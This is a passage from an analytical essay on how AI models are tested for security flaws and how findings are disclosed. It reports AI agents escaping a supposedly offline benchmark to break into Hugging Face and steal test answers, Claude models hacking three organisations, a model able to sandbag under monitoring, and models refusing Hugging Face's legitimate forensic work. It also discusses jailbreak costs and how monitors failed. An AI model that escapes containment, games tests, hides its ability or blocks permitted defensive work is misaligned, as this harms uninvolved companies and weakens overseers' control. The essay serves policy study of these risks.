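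Finding more flaws than anyone can fix could still help if it let maintainers repair the worst ones first. That requires reliable severity ratings, and a model that rates nine in ten findings as serious doesn't help them much in setting priorities. More reviewers and paid maintainers would now probably protect users better than more candidate flaws would. Anthropic first committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, compared with $4 million for organisations that support open-source software. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but volunteers still have to review each patch in their spare time.

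## When the testing itself causes harm

The argument's fifth premise is that searching for flaws and reporting them does less harm than it prevents. One harm, a backlog of unrepaired flaws, comes after the search. In 2026, some searches also did harm while they were running, including to companies that had never agreed to a test.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff discovered a break-in to its servers by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) that turned out to be OpenAI's.

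OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses the results to choose a model's safeguards before release, so it ran the test with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents that were stuck got onto the internet and looked for the answers there. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions. The theft didn't even help the agents cheat, because most of them already had answers that OpenAI's grading program would accept.

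According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took full control of at least one server, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, and that the public models had not been tampered with. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's agents entered four accounts on four outside services in all.

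A criminal with the same access could have done far more damage. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and advise its users to change their access tokens.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20, told Hugging Face, and publicly disclosed its part on July 21.

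OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. On June 27 an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

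*Shiny, Sharp Objects* (Taggart, 2026) compared the test to handling malware and called the lack of true isolation "extreme negligence". OpenAI says it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But a test of whether models can find unknown flaws should allow for them finding some in the test environment, and the June decision is hard to defend. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Removing those protections gives a better measure of what a model can do but also makes the test more dangerous.

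Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since the Morris worm of 1988 was also an experiment that got out of control. One difference is that Robert Morris meant to enter other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to enter Hugging Face's. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because of that intent, even if he had not meant to cause damage.

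### Three more companies

The incident led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to a company statement quoted in Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

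Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that made 1,000 such runs a day would break into somebody's systems about every seven weeks. All three cases involved the same partner's environment, so the rate elsewhere may be much lower, but even a small risk per run adds up over that many runs.

### Why some models refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The log was full of attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight model* (one whose parameters anyone can download). The model finished in hours work that would usually take days, and because it ran on Hugging Face's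 own computers, the credentials in the log never left the company.

Anthropic may not have been entirely free to set looser safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release.

SANS, which trains security professionals, objected that the offensive test had run with reduced safeguards while the defenders faced full ones. Ng (2026) argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. One incident can't establish that, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face itself said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have their own model ready before an emergency. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals may also help,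 but a company under attack has little time to apply.

### Cathedral and the limits of permission

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

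Cathedral had some permission. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the test as part of an authorised programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done inside. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice. Both could be right, since a tester can read very little data and still enter a system the rules put off limits. To settle the matter, outsiders would need a complete record of what the agents did.

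The two companies also disagree about the risk. Cathedral presented the result as a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software had exposed one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic called the national security claims exaggerated. It said the agents had seen some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

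Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarm, and Anthropic was less than a month from its stock-market debut. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, gave a more independent view after reading the draft at *The Washington Post*'s invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s report.

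Anthropic can permit tests of its own systems, but when it uses software that a supplier runs for many customers, the supplier also has to agree to the tests.

Clear permission can make a much deeper intrusion acceptable. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the agencies had been cooperating on the tests.

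### When criminals use the testers' tools

SATAN's critics feared in 1995 that a tool for administrators would also serve intruders. The clearest modern example of such a tool is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program first sold in 2012. It lets a red team imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. The team controls machines remotely and moves between them while the defenders try to detect it. Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, vets its customers, but criminals use stolen and altered copies.

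Nobody knows how many attacks have involved the program, but several organisations have partial figures. The security firm Proofpoint reported in 2021 that attackers' use of it rose 161% from 2019 to 2020. In 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware spread with illegal copies to more than 68 attacks on health-care organisations in over 19 countries. A Europol-coordinated police operation in June 2024 identified 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use, and service providers shut down 593 of them. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years.

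These figures show that criminal use was widespread and that the maker and the police could reduce it, but not how many attacks Cobalt Strike made possible. Criminals could have used something else, and some have since moved to rival tools. Defenders also get to know a popular tool well. When Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in 2025, they also relied on common open-source tools whose traces security staff already knew how to spot, as *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* points out.

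A red-teaming tool such as Cobalt Strike can stay useful to criminals for longer than an exploit such as EternalBlue. EternalBlue stopped working on each computer once its owner installed Microsoft's patch. Cobalt Strike does not depend on any one flaw, so an intruder can use it after getting in through any flaw that is still unpatched.

### Dangers that the tester creates

In all these cases, the flaws existed before the test. The lock comparison depends on that, so it is harder to apply when the test creates something new and dangerous.

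In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described such a test in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina worked for a small American company whose software proposed molecules for new medicines and normally steered away from toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed some 40,000 that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one with software, and the team made none of the molecules. It also did not publish the list, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions were.

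The lock comparison fits only the first of the study's two results, that ordinary drug-discovery software could be turned to designing poisons. That weakness existed before the study, other people could have noticed it, and companies that knew about it could restrict access to their software. The second result was a list of 40,000 molecules that might never have existed otherwise, and the human nervous system, unlike a lock, can't be changed to keep them out. The team could have given the same warning with a far shorter list, or with none. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

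Biologists have argued for longer about a similar problem in *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new abilities. They disagree about experiments that could make a virus more dangerous to people. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board first asked them to leave out the details, then accepted revised papers in 2012. The US government stopped funding some such experiments from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered a new halt in 2025.

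Supporters answer that the same virus may evolve anyway, and that health officials can prepare if they know which changes to look for. This treats nature as the attacker who would rediscover the flaw. The argument therefore depends on how likely the same combination of changes is to evolve naturally, a probability much like Rescorla's p_r. If that probability is small, the laboratory is the most likely source of the virus it is studying.

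An escape could also be far worse than anything in software, because a virus copies itself and a laboratory can't recall it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each laboratory working for a year on such flu viruses had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. If ten laboratories did so for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1% and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

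Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk many orders of magnitude lower. When experts disagree that much about the risk, the possible benefit has to be large and specific to justify the experiment. Better surveillance is a benefit, but officials can act on it only if they can predict a virus's behavior from its genes, which they often can't.

OpenAI's test has something in common with both the lock and the virus. The flaws at Hugging Face were already there, but OpenAI had created the attacker by training its main model to be persistent and then reducing its safeguards. The company expects other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon, which is a good reason to find out what such models can do. But that reason, like the virologists' appeal to evolution, does not show whether the test environment can contain what is being tested.

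### What makes a tester a guard

Yuval Elbar of the firm Alt Security told Newsweek how frightened he had been by the flaws his team found in software built on an Anthropic standard, then added, "But I'm the good guy." OpenAI's testers could have said the same. What distinguishes a guard from a burglar with good intentions is how the guard works, and five conditions cover most of it:

- **Permission:** the owner of the system has agreed to the test beforehand.
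- **Scope:** the agreement says which systems and methods it covers, and the tester keeps to it.
- **Containment:** the test can't reach anybody who has not agreed.
- **Care with data:** the tester looks at and keeps as little as possible, and protects any record of the flaws.
- **A duty to report:** the tester promptly tells the owner everything that matters, including mistakes.

| Case | Permission | Scope | Containment | Care with data | Report |
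|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | none | exceeded | failed | poor | late |
| Anthropic's three incidents | none | exceeded | failed | unclear | late |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | under rules | disputed | unclear | disputed | disputed |
| Criminals using Cobalt Strike | none | none | none | none | none |
| Toxic-molecule study | no owner to ask | kept | kept | list withheld | published |
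| Ferret flu experiments | funders only | kept | no known escape | disputed | published |

OpenAI's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, so the test failed on care with data as well as containment. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realized its agents were involved, nine days after they first ran commands there. The conditions are not enough for the two studies that created new dangers. The molecule team met nearly all of them and still produced a list that the world may be better off without. The flu researchers' funders approved the work, but nobody had asked the people a pandemic would have harmed.

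Alt Security ran controlled experiments and privately reported dozens of flaws. Many were still awaiting fixes when Matthews (2026) described the firm's findings in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. The firm had publicly identified five other flaws, all of which had fixes.

OpenAI has since tightened containment and monitoring. When its monitors raise one of their most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June run if its alert had counted as severe.

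American law may be slower to require reports of such accidents. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report certain serious events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill was drafted before either company had disclosed the incident. The exemption is sensible when a model misbehaves inside a closed test, since developers run such tests to see misbehaviour, but it should not apply once the model has broken into somebody else's computers.

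## Whether AI models can be tested like software

Hugging Face could close the flaws that OpenAI's agents had used because they were flaws in ordinary software. AI developers also attack the models themselves and justify this with the same five premises: the flaw already exists, an attacker may find it, the finder will not misuse it, it will be fixed, and the search does less harm than it prevents. How many of these premises hold for a model depends on what the test finds.

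### Three kinds of finding

Some tests find flaws in the ordinary software around a model. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could sometimes control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. All five premises hold in this case as well as they do for any website.

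Other tests find a weakness in a model's safeguards, usually a jailbreak. The lock comparison partly holds here, since a safeguard is meant to keep people out and a jailbreak gets them in. But a developer often can't tell which part of a model failed, as a locksmith usually can with a lock.

A test may also find a dangerous ability. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Such a test shows how strong a model's safeguards need to be. The developer can't patch the ability like a software flaw, because the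 skill that helps an attacker find a way into a network also helps the network's owner. It can only safeguard the ability, limit who has access to it or withhold the model.

Under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls a finding a security vulnerability if nearly everyone agrees that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. This category covers ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days.

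Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, such as flattering the user, deceiving people and handling a mental health crisis badly. For these, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, and asks among other things whether a fix exists and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products. The lock comparison fits the first group of problems, which Transluce more or less defined by that comparison, but it fits behavioural flaws badly. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager's delusions, there is no attacker to keep the flaw secret from, and parents would benefit from hearing about it immediately.

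Developers can still repair some behavioural flaws. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that many leading models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, including incitement to violence, without any jailbreak. It shared this finding with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's account of its work, reports that later versions tried this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The companies may already have been working on the problem, so the improvement may not be entirely due to FAR.AI's warning.

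### Whether attackers would find the same weakness

A safeguard is vulnerable to a jailbreak before anyone tries it, so the first premise holds here. But a jailbreak is an exploit as well as evidence of a vulnerability. Anyone who can paste it into a chat window can use it, so a tester's notes need more protection than a description of a software flaw would.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) provides good evidence on the second premise. FAR.AI combined known techniques into about 1,500 attacks and ran them under the same conditions against four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find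 a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | yes | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | no | more than $14,000, if one exists |

Some of the successful attacks used only techniques that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. A determined attacker would therefore almost certainly find a universal jailbreak for Grok and Gemini.

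It is much less certain that an attacker would find the same jailbreak as the tester. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in the two weaker models. Suppose a model has 300, an attacker will find three at random, and the developer blocks one. There is a 1% chance that the attacker would have found that one, and the attacker will still find 2.99 on average. Rescorla worried that repairs hardly shrink the supply of flaws, and here the supply may be even larger, because a small change of wording can make a new jailbreak. A repair helps much only if it blocks a whole family of jailbreaks.

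Jailbreaking a model with stronger safeguards takes more skill and patience. In December 2025 AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies said the times were about ten minutes and seven hours.

The figures for 2026 are no higher. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. For the next model, GPT-5.6, they found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of AI-chip time to search for such jailbreaks automatically, but the search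 still seems to have missed some that other people found.

Safeguards may have kept improving after 2025. The test results are hard to compare because the models and requests were different and the attackers had improved too. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Companies have also given the institute access that a criminal would not have. When it tested the safeguards on GPT-5, for example, it could use versions of the model trained to help with anything. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thinks a determined expert without such access would need weeks to break the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. The need for weeks of expert work would stop most people who want to build a bomb, but not a government.

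### How developers repair a model

A programmer usually repairs a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A model's behaviour instead comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can identify the ones that make a jailbreak possible. Developers therefore either train the model further or put a filter around it.

To retrain a model, the developer collects attacks that worked, generates many variations, and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to refuse them. The training also has to include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse too much. The developer then needs to know whether the model resists attacks in general or only the ones it has seen. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in a fixed set of jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker not used in training. In a second test, other attackers not used in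 training could read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success against Sol (1 − 0.59¹⁰) and a 59% chance against Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the tests leave out the filters that protect the public product. The test prompts are also fixed and came from attackers aimed at earlier models, which gives a new model an advantage.

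A filter is a smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, estimates how likely they are to be harmful, and blocks them if that likelihood is above a set level. The developer can replace the filter without changing the main model, so this is usually the faster fix.

Anthropic had to fix the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 quickly in June 2026. Three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the researchers' technique in over 99%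 of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model.

The new filter also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that a mild jailbreak gets an attacker only into this "safety margin" and not to anything dangerous. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a dangerous biology question.

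Anthropic's 99% figure is for the technique that Amazon reported, and it doesn't show how well the filter handles related techniques. A software fix can cover every case with a rule, such as a limit on the length of file names. No such rule separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because people can phrase the same request in countless ways. The filter and the model both learn from examples and have to generalise to the rest, so training on one technique may help them recognise variations of it but do little against related techniques.

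### How long a repair takes

Google uses this difficulty to explain why it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

FAR.AI's own test gives the reply some support. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class, and other developers were already running defences against each one. Among the weaker models, Gemini and Grok resisted biological requests well but did much worse on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave. Google evidently knew how to protect Gemini in one domain but had not done the same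 work in the others. This may be partly because biology is easier to guard. Gleave says the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer there, while much of the chemistry needed to make a weapon has ordinary industrial uses.

The AISI results fit Google's view better. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported against GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar methods. AISI also could not check how well OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5 had worked. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to every jailbreak, and says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

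Google is probably right that nobody will soon finish removing flaws from AI models, but this is a poor reason not to accept reports of them. Nobody will finish removing flaws from Linux either. Anthropic blocked one technique in about two weeks, and a company that can do that should want to hear about the next one. For a developer, it is more useful to know how many related techniques each fix blocks than whether every flaw can be removed. It can find out by testing variations that were not in the training examples, but few companies publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

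Gleave is more optimistic than the dispute with Google suggests. He has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade, and for most of that time he thought the problem was unsolvable. He now believes that defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful projects, because a model would have to understand what the attacker wants and work on it at length without any monitor noticing. He is less hopeful about tasks that attackers and defenders share, such as looking for software flaws, because a monitor can't easily tell which of them is asking.

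### Hosted models and downloaded copies

Millions of websites had to install the PHP maintainers' patch, but when the developer of a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own computers) changes the model or the filter, every user gets the change at once. An attacker also can't compare the old and new versions to learn what the flaw was, and will notice only that something has stopped working.

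By contrast, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a complete copy that the developer can't reach to repair. The developer may train a better version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. The attacker may not need a jailbreak either, since anyone with a copy can train it further until it stops refusing. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model when it comes out and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

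Under Rescorla's condition for disclosure, p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, installed software and hosted models differ in C_pub, the harm from public exploitation. C_pub is high for installed software because owners patch slowly. For a hosted model, the finder can wait for the repair before publishing, so C_pub is only the harm that attackers can still do afterwards. The table holds C_priv at 20 units and uses three hypothetical values for C_pub.

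| Case | C_pub | Disclosure pays if p_r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software with slow patching | 100 | 0.83 |
| Hosted model, repair blocks the whole family | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hosted model, repair blocks only the reported input | 30 | 0.60 |

If the repair is good, disclosing a jailbreak is worthwhile even when attackers would probably never have found it. But if the repair is narrow, attackers can use the published example to look for similar jailbreaks that still work. In that case, the finder can still tell the developer without publishing the example.

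The condition needs a change before it can apply to an open-weight model. Disclosure normally saves C_priv because a patch follows and ends the secret attacks. If no patch can reach the copies, attackers who were using the jailbreak secretly simply go on using it, and C_priv drops out of what disclosure saves. The condition becomes

p_r × C_pub > C_pub

which is false whatever the probability, since p_r can't be more than 1. Publishing a working jailbreak for a model that people have already downloaded therefore never reduces the harm that the condition measures. Transluce reaches much the same position by judgment. Its policy allows it to withhold dangerous details, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

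The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it leaves out what other people can do with a warning. A government that learns how easily an open model helps with poisons can monitor sales of the ingredients, and the developer can improve its next model. Neither needs the jailbreak itself to do this. And if anyone can remove the safeguards in an afternoon, C_pub for one more jailbreak is close to zero, so publishing it does little harm and little good.

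Until an open-weight model is first downloaded, its developer can repair it as completely as a hosted one, so testing for weaknesses is most valuable before release. One promising repair is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what a safeguard would have to protect. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective for open-weight models of proteins, but would not necessarily last if somebody trained the model further. A determined laboratory could put the knowledge back, though that takes more skill than removing a model's refusals.

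Even a perfect repair to a hosted model protects people only from attackers who use that model. If Claude refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok. Open-weight models are also catching up. In July 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The safeguards on the best hosted model may therefore delay an attacker by less than a year. That delay is still useful because defenders can use the same model to repair their systems in the meantime.

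### When publication favours attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe accepted that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, but argued that nobody could assume the same for AI. AI researchers were then debating whether to publish work that others could misuse, and many had borrowed their answers from the older debate about software flaws.

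"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge or could not use it. Defenders gain a lot if the publication leads people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and it can easily reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws often meet the last two conditions, because a patch is often a small change that the maker can send over the internet. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people instead of programs. If someone publishes a better way of imitating voices, no software update can stop grandparents from believing a fake call from a grandchild in trouble. Banks and families can change their habits, but that takes years.

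Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research in general, not only jailbreaks. Their paper appeared a few months before OpenAI began selling access to its language models over the internet. Hosted models have since weakened part of the argument, because a fix to a hosted model spreads faster than any software patch. The argument remains strong for open-weight models, because a fix can't reach the copies people have downloaded, and for dangerous abilities, which have no fix. It is also strong for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because one company's fix doesn't protect the others' customers.

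Sinha and colleagues accept much of this, but they argue in their 2025 paper that testing AI should be a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, not a separate profession. They point out that security already has flaws nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a flaw in processor design. Another is the insecure design of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Too many networks rely on the protocol for anyone to replace it. Security staff patch particular attacks where they can, make the rest harder to carry out, and build systems that survive when one part fails.

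Sinha and colleagues propose that testers record each jailbreak as an instance of a class of weakness, much as software catalogues list both individual flaws and their general types. A developer could then see when ten reports describe the same problem. Sinha and colleagues also want AI testers to start from a realistic picture of the attacker and to adopt written rules of engagement, which specify in advance what a team may attack and how. OpenAI's escape at Hugging Face a year later was a good argument for such rules.

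The opposing view is that AI is different enough from software to need its own reporting centres, bounties and expectations, and that rules designed for software would get in the way while AI is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the distinction. The ChatGPT Agent flaws support this answer, since a team that tested only the model or only the website could have missed an attack that needed both. The case for a single profession is less persuasive for behavioural flaws, which can cause harm without anyone trying to break into the system. A psychologist may be better than a hacker at finding out how a chatbot treats a suicidal user, and Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in such experts.

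### What a test that finds nothing proves

When a model survives a red team, the result reflects the team's skill as well as the model's security, but companies have an interest in mentioning only the model. Feffer and colleagues criticised this habit in a 2024 paper. They argued that offering red-teaming as the cure for every possible risk of AI verges on "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. The exercises they compared had so little in common that a customer would learn almost nothing from a company's truthful statement that it had red-teamed a model.

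They criticize vague claims but do not deny that companies can use red-teaming well behind closed doors. FAR.AI avoids much of the problem in its test by naming the models, defining success, putting a price on failure and stating that a clean result does not certify safety. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol is still easy to misread. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that model, while AISI had found them in every round of testing before launch. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal, as a patient expert would, and held back some known attacks. Before releasing the model to the public, OpenAI had also blocked the attacks that AISI reported.

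A test in which every attack fails can show, at best, that successful attacks are rare. Suppose that FAR.AI had drawn all of its 1,500 or so attacks at random from a much larger set, and that a share *s* of that set would work. The chance that all 1,500 fail is (1 − *s*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *s* is more than 0.2%. If they all failed, a tester could be fairly confident that no more than one attack in 500 would succeed. But an attacker who can make 500 attempts needs only one success. The figure also covers only attacks drawn from the same set in the same way, so it doesn't apply to a new kind of attack devised by an expert.

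Negative results are even weaker evidence when evaluators are looking for a dangerous ability, because the model may have failed for an irrelevant reason. GPT-5.5 could not complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, it got stuck on the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the test showed little about what it could have done to the control system itself. Evaluators can also stop a test too soon. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable its agents appeared.

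A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI did not find that the model does this unprompted, and its other tests suggested that Astra keeps to security restrictions better than its predecessor. But unlike a lock, a model that can do this can appear weaker than it is, so a low score on a test of ability is not good evidence that it lacks the ability unless the tester can independently check that it tried.

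Two competent testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI found in its tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. Later that month, AISI ran simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain (the outside code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By then, OpenAI had added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore give more weight to a failure in one realistic test than to passes in several others, because the failure shows that the behaviour is possible even if the other tests did not produce it.

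## Who may test AI models and whom they must tell

A tester who gets past a model's safeguards still has to tell someone who can fix them. Anyone who finds a software flaw can report it to the maker, and to CERT/CC if the maker doesn't answer. Someone who finds a jailbreak has fewer options, which depend on who made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak makes possible.

### What each company accepts

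Suppose a graduate student with no contacts in the industry finds a universal jailbreak that gets several leading chatbots to give detailed advice on biological weapons. The table shows where the student could report it and where people can report other jailbreaks. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rely on an August 2026 essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Company and type of jailbreak | Where a report can go | Secrecy | Top reward |
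|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | private bounty, by application | permanent unless Anthropic consents | $35,000 |
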